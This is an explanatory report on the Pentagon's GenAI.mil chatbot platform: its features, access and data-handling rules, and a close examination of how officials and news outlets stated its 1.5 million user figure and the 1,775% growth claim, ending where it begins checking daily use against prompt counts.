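# GenAI.mil and its 1.5 million users: the Pentagon's 2026 figures on AI adoption

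## What is GenAI.mil?

GenAI.mil is a website that gives the US Department of Defense's military, civilian and contractor staff access to commercial generative AI. The department, commonly called the Pentagon after its headquarters, has more than 3 million personnel and has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The site opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, a government edition of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the chatbot Grok became available on the site on 31 August 2026, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). By late September, the Pentagon was counting more than 2 million users in one week, as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

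The Marine Corps defines generative AI as a class of AI models that imitate the structure of their training data to create new text, images, audio or video. A chatbot such as Gemini responds to requests in ordinary language by composing a likely answer rather than looking one up, so its answers can be fluent but wrong.

### What a user finds on the site

GenAI.mil opens to a chat window. A green banner at the top of the page reminds users what they may and may not share, according to Lane's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, an Air Force account of the launch. Users type a question or an instruction, read the reply and ask for changes, and the site saves the conversation. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a service-wide message of 21 January, has the fullest official list of functions, which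 includes chat, file upload, answers drawn from the user's own documents, web search and a mode called deep research.

Answering questions from supplied documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For example, a contracting officer might upload a 200-page statement of work, which sets out what a supplier must deliver, and ask which deadlines fall before June. The software searches the file for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Without that step, the model would have to rely on its training data, which doesn't include this statement of work. Google Cloud (2025), the Google division that supplies the service, listed extracting key terms from statements of work and summarizing policy handbooks among its example uses. The Marine Corps said the site accepts PDF, Word and plain-text files. The Navy's list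 adds PowerPoint slides and images, according to *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026).

Web grounding works the same way, except that the passages come from a Google search, so users can ask about recent events. Deep research is for bigger questions. The model runs a series of searches, reads the results and writes a report, which takes minutes instead of seconds.

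Grounding GenAI.mil in Google Search gives the model real text to work from, but the model still writes the answer and can misread a passage or miss the one that matters. The Department of War therefore overstated the benefit when it promised in its launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that this grounding would "ensure outputs are reliable". Six weeks later, the Marine Corps warned its people that such tools "may produce inaccurate, biased, or incomplete information" and made each user accountable for anything they produce with the site.

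In January the Marine Corps listed tools for building agents (customized assistants that carry out recurring, multi-step tasks) as a future feature of GenAI.mil. By May the site had an "Agent Factory" for building them, as the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).

### Who can log in, and what they may type in

To use GenAI.mil, a person needs a common access card and a computer on the Pentagon's nonclassified network, according to Lane. The card is the department's standard identity card, and its chip unlocks department computers. The network carries ordinary office work. Marines must also use a government-furnished computer, not a private phone or laptop.

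The Marine Corps has a required introductory course on AI that runs on any device, including phones, but the course's links to GenAI.mil work only on a computer with a card reader. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* allows Marines who take the course on their own devices to practice on commercial chatbots instead. Someone who seldom works at a government computer, such as an infantryman, is allowed to use GenAI.mil but has few chances to do so.

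The Pentagon has certified the site for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5. CUI is government information that is not classified, but law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts how it is handled. A supplier's bid for a contract or the drawings of an export-controlled part can be CUI. Agencies marked such material inconsistently. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2024) describes the CUI program as a remedy, with an office of the National Archives managing one registry of categories for the whole government.

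Impact Level 5 (IL5) is a security grade for the cloud that holds the data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets impact levels by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow if it leaked, or if someone altered it or cut off access to it. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* began with six levels and now has four, because the agency folded levels 1 and 3 into the ones above them. According to Microsoft's summary for its government customers, level 5 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) that needs more protection than level 4 provides, as well as unclassified national security systems. Classified data starts at level 6. The grade does not measure whether a chatbot's answers are right.

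The certification lets staff put CUI into GenAI.mil. Pentagon policy bars them from putting it into commercial chatbots that lack approval for it. For example, an officer who wants to shorten a CUI-marked memorandum may paste it into the version of Gemini on GenAI.mil but not into the public version.

The rules on personal data changed during the year. Under the Marine Corps message of January 2026, a sergeant writing an award citation for a corporal could upload a CUI-marked exercise report as background, but no personally identifiable information, which, read literally, included even the corporal's name. By 29 November a looser authorization had replaced that rule. It permits 36 categories of personal data, including names, ranks, birth dates and Social Security numbers, according to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, an online guide for Marines. Its instructions are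 to enter only what the task needs. The sergeant may now enter the corporal's name and rank, but not the corporal's medical records or a page from a secret plan. The rule on health data is awkward because "medical information" is among the 36 permitted categories while "protected health information" remains prohibited. In July the Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* required a privacy assessment and an approval for each specific use of personal data on any platform, and it is unclear whether the newer authorization relaxes that requirement.

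### The people and offices

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, heads the department. The official most closely tied to GenAI.mil is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer. He was sworn in on 20 May 2025, according to his office's announcement, *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025). Michael had worked in the Pentagon years earlier as a White House fellow, but he spent most of his career in business, including four years as chief business officer of the ride-hailing company Uber, according to his official Department of War biography, *Emil Michael*.

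The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the site. The office's job is to speed up the department's use of data and AI, both in combat systems and in offices. Hegseth has placed the CDAO under Michael, according to *On Science and Technology Posture* (2026), Michael's written testimony to a House subcommittee of 14 May. Michael therefore announces the user figures for a platform he is responsible for, which is a good reason to look at how he words them, though not a reason to disbelieve them.

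Stanley has led the CDAO since early 2026. Hegseth named him on 12 January, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief*, about five weeks after GenAI.mil opened. He came from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. He had earlier run the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2021 and 2022, according to CDAO's *Cameron Stanley*. Maven began in 2017 as an effort to have AI pick out threats in drone video. In his testimony, Stanley called GenAI.mil the department's official platform for frontier AI, meaning the most capable commercial models. He also listed it among the CDAO's "pacesetting projects", short, focused efforts that he contrasted with the Pentagon's slower traditional programs.

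A smaller team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, led the launch. The Pentagon credited the cell in its release, and the Air Force program manager Lane quoted said the CDAO and the cell had led the work, with help from Air Force network engineers and many other departments.

### The launch of 9 December 2025

Michael unveiled the site in a keynote speech at DefenseTalks, a conference that the trade publication DefenseScoop hosts. He said that by the end of that week, 3 million employees, troops and contractors "are going to have AI on their desktop, every single one" (DefenseScoop, *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools*, 2025). Several people at the Pentagon first saw the tool as a pop-up on their screens, and some wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test. By the next morning, posters around the building and an email from Hegseth had reassured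 them, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Hegseth also sent all staff a memorandum telling them to make the tool part of their daily work at once.

In the release, the Pentagon presented Gemini for Government as the first of several AI products that the site would host, offered free training to all its employees, and linked the project to the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July. Hegseth spoke of "pushing all of our chips in" on AI, and Michael called it "America's next Manifest Destiny".

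Google's announcement the same day described the product very differently. Google Cloud wrote that the CDAO had selected Gemini for Government to support the department's "unclassified business processes". Its examples were simplifying the paperwork for new staff, generating compliance checklists, speeding up contracts and, closest to combat, assessing risks for operational planning. Google added that it never uses the department's data on the platform to train its public models.

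Google's account is the better guide to what staff received. 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* quoted Hegseth calling the website "the future of American warfare" but, based on the information available that day, described it as a custom chatbot interface for Gemini that could take some sensitive data. Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, according to Military Times, and the department is developing separate AI for its classified networks. Michael also described the tool modestly in June 2026, when an interviewer at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, asked him about its risks. "We're talking about the average employee," he replied, according to the transcript of *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026).

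### The 1.5 million figure

Having a tool on 3 million desktops does not mean that 3 million people use it, and users can be counted in more than one way. Unique users are all the people who have used a service at least once since it opened, so their number never falls. Daily active users are the people who use it on a given day, and their number can fall to zero. If everyone in an office of ten tries the site on Monday and only one person uses it for the rest of the week, then on Friday the office has ten unique users and one daily active user.

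On 20 May 2026, and again on 12 June, Michael said that the number of AI users in the department had risen from about 80,000 to about 1.5 million. It is unclear whether he was counting everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil or only daily users. In his testimony of 14 May he credited the platform with "over 1.4 million unique users", but at the Hudson Institute four weeks later he spoke of one and a half million people "using AI every day". If the later figure is an updated count of unique users, it includes people who logged in only once. If it is a count of daily users, more than two in five of the department's people use AI every day, based on his total of 3.5 million, which is a far larger claim. Reporters also described the figure differently. DefenseScoop (2026) wrote only that 1.5 million personnel were now using the platform, while Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went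 from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, wrote of 1.5 million daily users. The date of the starting figure is also unclear. The Department of War's article on the May speech, *Senior DOW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026), places the 80,000 before Michael took office, but in June he placed them in December 2025.

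## What did the Pentagon say in May and June 2026, and how was it reported?

On 20 May, Michael said that 1.5 million people used AI, and on 12 June he said that 1.5 million used it every day. Some news outlets then reported that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users, but he had not said that about GenAI.mil on either date.

### 20 May: 1.5 million "AI-users"

The May statement came at Special Operations Forces Week in Tampa, Florida, an annual gathering of elite military units, officials and defense companies. The event draws more than 20,000 people, according to DVIDS's *SOF Week 2026* (2026), a photo caption from the military's media service. Michael was the main speaker on a panel titled "The Asymmetric Edge: Lethal AI & Autonomy in Special Operations", which Military Embedded Systems previewed in *SOF Week panel on lethal AI and autonomous systems* (2026). Lauren Bedula of the advisory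 firm Beacon Global Strategies moderated, and the other panelists were the chief executive of a defense software company and a venture capital investor. Because the panel was about weapons and drones rather than office software, it is harder to tell whom Michael was counting.

In its own article on the panel that day, the Department of War (2026) reported Michael as saying that the department had an average of about 80,000 "AI-users" before he took the job and now had about 1.5 million, out of 3 million personnel. It also credited him with saying that the department had gained some 1.42 million AI users in a year, "a 1,775% increase". The article quotes Michael directly on drones, recruitment and the pace of AI progress, but it paraphrases him on all of these numbers. The percentage can be calculated from the 80,000 and 1.5 million figures, and it is unclear whether Michael did this on stage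 or the article's writer did it afterwards.

The article does not mention GenAI.mil. Michael told the audience that the Pentagon uses AI at three levels: enterprise (ordinary office work), intelligence, and warfighting. A department-wide count of AI users could include people at all three. Most of the people counted were probably GenAI.mil users, though, since six days earlier he had said that site alone had more than 1.4 million unique users.

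The trade press differed on how much the number mattered. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Asymmetric Edge* (2026) covered the panel at length, from drone purchasing to security clearances, but left out the user figure. Smith (2026) led with it two days after the panel in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, an article on the government news site ExecutiveGov. Smith took the numbers from the Pentagon, so the article does not confirm them independently. It gave 1.5 million as the department's "AI user base" and, further down, "more than 1.3 million users" as the figure for GenAI.mil. Smith named no source for the smaller number, which was probably an older count, since it is lower than the one in Michael's testimony of the week before. Even so, Smith was right to separate the department's AI users from the site's users, which most of the reporting in June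 did not do.

### 12 June: "using AI every day"

At the Hudson Institute, Michael was answering a question about GenAI.mil from his interviewer, Dan Patt, a senior fellow there. Michael had complained that the previous administration had no applied AI strategy, and Patt objected that there had been one, which he had printed out and read. Michael replied that a strategy on paper is only an idea on paper. Patt then asked whether GenAI.mil was basically a matter of making a chat interface available across the department.

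Michael agreed and returned to the argument about strategy. He said his predecessors had lacked an "action plan", and cited as evidence that only 80,000 of the department's people were users in December 2025. Michael himself had been in office for more than six months by then. He said people had not known where to go for AI or what they could use it for, and the rules were unclear. The department then put Gemini on its unclassified networks, he said, and 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were now "using AI every day".

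Those words come from the Hudson Institute transcript, which software produced and staff only lightly edited, and which carries a warning that it may contain errors. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* quotes the same sentence almost identically, including "every day", which confirms that Michael said it.

Patt did not ask how the department had arrived at the number. He next asked about hallucinations (false statements that AI models make up) and whether staff stay engaged when they hand their work to a model.

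### What changed between the two statements

The number of users was given as 1.5 million in both May and June, but nearly all the other details changed. The stated size of the workforce rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, which lowered the share of users from half to about 43%. The 80,000 figure was dated to before Michael's arrival in May 2025 in the first account, and to December 2025 in the second. The 1.5 million were described as "AI-users" in Tampa, and in June as people who used AI every day.

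It is a little odd that the main number did not change between May and June, because the count of GenAI.mil users had been rising quickly. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate, put it at more than 1.2 million "discrete users" on 23 April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Three weeks later Michael told Congress it was over 1.4 million. At that pace, the total would have reached nearly 1.7 million by the time he spoke at Hudson. Growth may have slowed, but the repetition suggests that Michael was reusing his May figure in June and describing it more loosely, rather than announcing a new count of daily AI users.

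As worded, neither statement was a count of GenAI.mil's daily users. The May statement included no platform or frequency. The June statement included a frequency, but Michael applied it to "AI" rather than to the site. He probably meant GenAI.mil, since Patt had asked about the site and Michael had just mentioned the launch of Gemini, and a reporter could fairly take it that way. "Every day" is a weaker basis for a statistic, because in conversation it often just means "routinely", and Michael didn't specify a day or an averaging period.

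### How the figure changed in print

DefenseScoop was the first to report the Hudson talk and the first to replace Michael's "AI" with "GenAI.mil". It wrote in its headline and opening sentence that 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil. It left "every day" out of both, which brought its version close to what he had told Congress about unique users. Further down, it quoted his sentence in full, so readers could compare the paraphrase with his words. For December, though, DefenseScoop kept Michael's broader category and reported 80,000 "AI users", so the article compares users of any AI in December with users of one website in June.

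Constantin, writing for the technology site The Next Web on 15 June, removed that mismatch by applying both numbers to GenAI.mil, which now had "1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at launch". Each part of that description comes from Michael, who was answering a question about GenAI.mil, said "every day" and dated the 80,000 to December. But he never combined them this way, and doing so changes the story. Michael said 80,000 people were using AI before the department gave everybody access to Gemini, whereas in Constantin's version GenAI.mil opened to a poor reception, with 80,000 users, and grew rapidly after the Pentagon added Gemini. That cannot be right, because Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the first day, when it was the only product there.

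Constantin also wrote that the Pentagon had since added ChatGPT and Grok. DefenseScoop had described both as still to come, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that they arrived only on 31 August. The error could mislead anyone trying to explain the growth, because it implies that a choice of models helped attract users. Everyone who used GenAI.mil up to June was using Gemini. Constantin also called the rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million the fastest rollout of workplace AI in government history, but did not compare it with any other.

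TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* then repeated the daily figure as an estimate. It said GenAI.mil was "now estimated to have around 1.5 million daily users", without naming anyone who had made an estimate. This wording made an official's remark in an interview look like a measurement. The article also left out the 80,000 figure, so readers learned the size of the user base but not how much it had grown.

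The quotation in TechRadar's headline has a similar problem. It comes from Glassman, who was speaking at the April conference where he gave the figure of 1.2 million, but TechRadar credited it to Michael and presented it as advice to Pentagon staff in general. Glassman was recalling what he had told one short-handed team that owed Congress a report, and explaining why he would not go back to Congress without one. TechRadar's account is therefore poor evidence of what Michael said, including what he said about daily users.

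Fortune was more cautious about the number but less careful about the dates. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026), published on 19 June, left out "every day" and did not tie the 1.5 million to GenAI.mil. It reported that 80,000 personnel had been using "commercial AI tools" in December 2025 and that the number had since grown to 1.5 million. Michael had spoken only of users, and Rogelberg's addition of "commercial" matters if some of the department's people were already using AI tools built by the military. Rogelberg also applied the 1,775% from May to the December starting point from June. The arithmetic still works because the two numbers are the same, but the Pentagon had described a rise over a year, and Fortune reported it as a rise over six months.

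The accounts differ as follows.

| Account | The 1.5 million are | The 80,000 are |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War, on the May panel | "AI-users" in the department | average AI users before Michael took office |
| Smith | AI users, with a separate 1.3 million for GenAI.mil | AI users a year earlier |
| Hudson Institute transcript, June | people "using AI every day" | users in December 2025 |
| DefenseScoop, June | people using GenAI.mil | AI users in December |
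| Constantin | daily users of GenAI.mil | users of GenAI.mil at its launch |
| TechRadar | estimated daily users of GenAI.mil | absent |
| Rogelberg | personnel using AI | users of commercial AI tools in December 2025 |

The reporters also described the same 43% of the workforce differently. Constantin called it "nearly half" and described a surge, TechRadar put it at more than two-fifths and called it a success story, and Fortune described adoption in its headline as "still under 50%".

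### The question of quality

Fortune usefully went beyond the count and questioned whether the work is any good. Rogelberg wrote that the jury was still out, and the evidence officials had offered, two stories about reports to Congress, supports her caution. Michael said at Hudson that AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Glassman said that after about a week, his short-handed team told him their report was the best they had written in five years. That judgment came from the people who wrote the report, and outsiders cannot check it because Glassman did not identify the report.

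Constantin made the same point in The Next Web, despite accepting the daily figure without question. Constantin wrote that the Pentagon had not released error rates, accuracy figures or any internal assessment of what GenAI.mil produces. Their absence doesn't cast doubt on the number of users. But the 1.5 million, however one reads it, measures use rather than results, and people can use a tool heavily and still get poor work out of it.

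The Pentagon did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Rogelberg did not report what she had asked, so the lack of response does not show that officials were unwilling to explain how they had counted.

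## Where does the figure of 80,000 come from, and what does the 1,775% rise measure?

The 1,775% rise depends heavily on its starting point of 80,000 users, and Michael did not explain in May or June who those users were. They cannot be everyone in the department who had tried generative AI, because the Air Force counted more than 700,000 users of one earlier chatbot. The 80,000 may be an average of regular users. If so, the percentage probably compares two different kinds of count.

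### The calculation

A percentage rise is the number added divided by the number at the start. Going from 80,000 users to 1.5 million adds 1,420,000, and 1,420,000 ÷ 80,000 = 17.75, which is a rise of 1,775%. The final number is 18.75 times the first. (The multiple is one higher than the rise because something that has risen by 100% has already doubled.)

The 1,775% figure looks more precise than it is, since both inputs are round numbers. With a starting figure of 75,000, the rise would be 1,900%, and with 85,000 it would be about 1,665%. The inputs are only precise enough to describe the growth as roughly nineteenfold.

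### Before May 2025, or December 2025?

According to the Department of War article, the figure of 80,000 dates from before Michael took office, but in his June remarks he dated it to December 2025. The rise therefore took at least a year by the article's dating and about half a year by Michael's.

Both dates could be right if the number of users stayed flat between them. That would mean AI use in the department did not grow during Michael's first six months in office. This is a little hard to believe, because a new Army service attracted about 19,000 people within weeks of opening in May 2025, and other tools would have had to lose about as many users as it gained.

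Michael spoke to reporters about his AI plans on 8 December 2025, the day before GenAI.mil opened. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) reported the conversation in detail but included no count of existing users. Michael talked of sending AI tools to "some portion, if not all, of the 3 million users at the Pentagon". By "users" he meant the entire workforce, so he does not always use the word for people who use AI.

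According to Constantin, GenAI.mil itself had 80,000 users at launch. That does not fit Michael's June answer, which put the 80,000 before the launch. It also does not fit the May account, in which 80,000 was the average number of users before May 2025, because GenAI.mil did not open until December 2025.

One phrase in Michael's June answer suggests that the 80,000 could be GenAI.mil users. According to the Hudson Institute transcript, he said on 12 June that December was "less than six months ago", which, taken strictly, would mean after 12 December, when GenAI.mil was already open. But the site reached more than a million unique users in its first 30 days, according to the description of a podcast interview with Michael by Guo and Gil (2026), *AI and the Future of Warfare*. At that average pace, it would have passed 80,000 on its third day. Even if the 80,000 were GenAI.mil users, the figure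 would reflect a few days of rapid growth and would not be evidence of a slow start.

### The military's earlier chatbots

The armed services had been running their own generative AI tools for more than a year before GenAI.mil launched. Three services have published user counts, though the counts do not all measure the same thing.

The largest was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024 as an experiment. Its name combines NIPRNet, the Pentagon's main unclassified network, with GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. By mid-September 2024 the laboratory said that more than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) had tried it, according to Military Times (2024). Staff from the other services could also use it, and in December 2025 an Air Force spokesperson said that more than 700,000 people across the department had used it, according to DefenseScoop's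 *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

Both NIPRGPT figures count unique users, not regular users. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports the same two numbers, but it doesn't independently confirm them because it also got them from the laboratory and an Air Force spokesperson. The Air Force had some reason to present a tool it was closing as a success, but it described the 700,000 more clearly than Michael described his 80,000, because it named the tool and said these people had used it.

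A small team at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center created CamoGPT. The team hosted freely available models from companies such as Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own, and offered them on both the ordinary network and a classified one. *Army Intelligence* (Comanse, 2025), an article in an Army magazine, reports that CamoGPT had 75,000 users by August 2025 but does not define a user. The number was probably a running total, because daily use was much lower. Captain Aidan Doyle, an engineer on the project, told WIRED in early 2025 that around 4,000 people used CamoGPT each day, according to a report that the advocacy group STARRS has reposted.

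The Army opened a second service, the Enterprise Large Language Model Workspace, on 15 May 2025. It runs on Ask Sage, a commercial product that lets users choose among models from several companies. Access was free for the first 30 days, after which users needed a paid subscription through their own organization, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025). The Army used the Workspace to write that article, as a demonstration.

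Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said in June 2025 that the Workspace had grown from about zero users to about 19,000 in less than 45 days. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025) noted that the free trial may explain some of that growth. Garciga did not say how many people stayed once they needed a subscription. The CDAO funded a $10 million expansion of the service to the Pentagon's central offices and to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces around the world. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reported that the Workspace was still running in January 2026, with more than 23 models, and that the Army was keeping CamoGPT as a research platform.

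Other tools make the total even less certain. The Navy introduced a technical support assistant called Amelia in 2023, but Military Times mentioned it without giving a user count. The Coast Guard has its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton, but the service is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so its staff should not appear in the Pentagon's figures.

### What could the 80,000 be?

If "AI users" means people who had ever used one of these tools, 80,000 is far too low for December 2025. NIPRGPT's total alone is almost nine times as large. Even without NIPRGPT, the user counts for the two Army tools add up to 94,000, so the number of distinct users would be 80,000 or fewer only if at least 14,000 people had used both. The Workspace opened five days before Michael took office, so an average from before his arrival could include few of its users, but a count for December should include all of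 them.

Michael's figure of 80,000 matches the laboratory's September 2024 count for NIPRGPT's first months. An official could easily have found that count. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, published in early 2026, prints it next to the 700,000. But no source connects Michael's figure with the laboratory's, and the match may be a coincidence. CamoGPT's 75,000 is nearly as close. If Michael did take his number from the Air Force, it covered one tool in two services and was 15 months out of date by December 2025.

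A better explanation is that the 80,000 were people who used AI regularly. The May article called the figure "an average", which fits the number of users in a typical day, week or month better than it fits a running total. An average of 80,000 active users across all the tools is also plausible. CamoGPT's 4,000 daily users were about 5% of its later total of 75,000. If the same share of NIPRGPT's 700,000 users had been active each day, that would be about 37,000 people. This estimate is crude because CamoGPT's total was probably smaller when it had 4,000 daily users, so the true share may have been higher. Counting weekly or monthly users would raise the result further.

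The Army's decisions help explain why far fewer people kept using a chatbot than the 700,000 who tried one. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks. Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) reports that Garciga praised it for training but said its security was not good enough for personal information and sensitive contract data. A soldier used to NIPRGPT would have had to switch to CamoGPT or, from May, to a service that was free for only a month. Michael was right that people had trouble knowing where to go for AI, but his number leaves out most of those who had already tried it.

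The 80,000 may instead count only users of "commercial AI tools", as Fortune reported. In that case, it would mainly cover the Workspace, which had 19,000 users in June and could have grown to 80,000 by December, but the Army has published no later count that would confirm or rule this out. It is also hard to separate commercial tools from the rest, because the Air Force described even NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools.

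The category could also be wider than chatbots. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to track the battlefield and select targets, had more than 50,000 users. He also spoke of a four-fold increase in users. If that increase refers to Maven, the system had at least 12,500 users before it, and if the 80,000 includes them, even fewer of the 80,000 were chatbot users.

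### The rise from other starting points

The percentage mostly reflects how few people the Pentagon counted at the start, because small changes to a low starting figure have a large effect on it. If the department had started with 40,000 users, the rise to 1.5 million would be 3,650%, and if it had started with 160,000, about 838%. The number of users added would differ much less, at 1.46 million in the first case and 1.34 million in the second.

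The table repeats the calculation with the published counts for the earlier tools. The combined starting figures are sums of these counts, calculated as if nobody used more than one tool, so they are the highest totals the published counts allow.

| Starting figure | Who it counts | Users added | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | Michael's "AI users" | 1,420,000 | 1,775% |
| 94,000 | users of CamoGPT and the Workspace | 1,406,000 | 1,496% |
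| 700,000 | everyone who had used NIPRGPT | 800,000 | 114% |
| 794,000 | users of all three tools | 706,000 | 89% |

Using NIPRGPT's 700,000 users as the baseline instead of 80,000 reduces the number of users added by 44% and the percentage increase by about 94%. The total then slightly more than doubles instead of rising nineteenfold.

The fair starting figure depends on what the 1.5 million counts. It is probably a running total, since it is close to the 1.4 million unique users in Michael's testimony to Congress. If so, it should be compared with another running total, and the best one available is NIPRGPT's 700,000. The average of 80,000 regular users would be the right starting figure only if the 1.5 million were also regular users. Comparing an average with a running total makes growth look much faster than it was.

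The 114% figure also has a weakness, because it compares the user counts of two products, not the number of people in the department who had ever used AI. Some NIPRGPT users may never have logged in to GenAI.mil. The 1.5 million would exclude them even though they had used AI at work, so the true rise in the number of people who had ever used it would be higher than 114%.

Even if all 794,000 users of the three earlier tools had moved to GenAI.mil, about 700,000 of its 1.5 million users would be people who had not used any of the three. That minimum is roughly the number of users NIPRGPT attracted in its 18 months.

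## Did 1.5 million people use it every day?

GenAI.mil almost certainly did not have 1.5 million daily users. About 1.5 million people had used it at least once by the time Michael spoke in June, so nearly all of them would have had to come back every day. Users also typed far too few prompts (questions and instructions) for that. The total allows for an average of at most roughly 600,000 users per working day, and the true average was probably much lower. In September James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that about half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day", as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026).

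### The running total

About two-thirds of the 1.5 million people whom Michael cited in June had tried the site by early January, a month after its launch. Karen Dahut, who heads the Google business that sells to governments, said it had 500,000 users within a week and 1 million within a month, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Dahut was promoting her company's product, but the Pentagon's own counts fit hers. On 2 February an official gave a total of 1.1 million unique users, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The War Department's February release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, also celebrated passing a million in "just two months".

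Growth then slowed sharply. The total had reached 1.2 million in March, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, and on 23 April Glassman was still saying "more than 1.2 million". On the same day Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, gave Nextgov a figure of more than 1.3 million, which the article described as people "actively" using the site. "Actively" was probably a loose description of the running total, much like Michael's "every day" seven weeks later. About a week after Kliger gave his figure, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave the same number for everyone who had ever used the platform.

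The official figures for May range from 1.3 million to 1.5 million. Michael's figure rose from "over 1.4 million" on 14 May to about 1.5 million on 20 May. On 22 May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gave 1.3 million, citing an undated LinkedIn post from Michael's office. Hegseth was still using 1.3 million in June, according to AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, a sponsored article promoting Google's service.

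Officials most likely kept repeating an old total after colleagues had started using a newer one. Rounding can explain the rest of the gap. If "over 1.4 million" meant 1.45 million on 14 May, Michael could fairly have called it about 1.5 million six days later. His Tampa figure may also have included users of other AI tools, but the gap can be explained without them.

More than 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil by 23 June, according to the CDAO (2026). If the total grew steadily from 1.4 million on 14 May, it was about 1.55 million on 12 June, the day of the Hudson Institute interview. Michael's 1.5 million was therefore about right as a count of people who had ever used the site, whether he had a new number or was repeating the one from May. It could also have been the number of daily users only if almost everyone who had ever tried the site was using it every day.

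The reported total has barely changed since. Stanley, the head of the CDAO, put it at almost 1.7 million at a conference on 30 June, as Kelley reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). ExecutiveGov's account of the same appearance omits the "almost". *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the department gave 1.7 million again on 31 August, and Mazol repeated the figure on 22 September. Either hardly anyone new tried the site over the summer, or officials stopped updating the number. The second explanation is a real possibility because the earlier figure of 1.3 million also stayed in use for a long time.

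The table lists the published counts with the unit that each speaker or publication used.

| Date | Count | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 500,000 | users, a week after launch | Nextgov |
| Early January 2026 | 1 million | users, a month after launch | Nextgov |
| 2 February | 1.1 million | "unique users" | DefenseScoop |
| March | 1.2 million | employees who had used the site | Engadget |
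| 23 April | more than 1.2 million | "discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | more than 1.3 million | people "actively" using the site | Nextgov |
| 1 May | over 1.3 million | personnel who "have used the platform" | War Department |
| 14 May | over 1.4 million | "unique users" | Michael's testimony |
| 20 May | about 1.5 million | "AI-users" in the department | Department of War |
| 22 May | 1.3 million | users, from an undated post | CDO Magazine |
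| 12 June | 1.5 million | people "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| June | more than 1.3 million | unique users | AFCEA |
| 23 June | over 1.6 million | personnel who "have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO |
| 30 June | almost 1.7 million | users | Kelley |
| 31 August | 1.7 million | users | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | personnel who "have used GenAI.mil" | Harper |
| 22 September | about 500,000 | "power users" | Harper |
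| 24 September (published) | more than 2 million | users in one week | Graham |

### Checking daily use against the number of prompts

Staff log in to GenAI.mil with their identity cards, so the department should be able to count exactly how many people use it each day. It does not appear to have published that number for any day. The prompt totals allow a rough check. Anyone who uses the chatbot on a given day sends it at least one prompt, so there cannot be more users than prompts that day.

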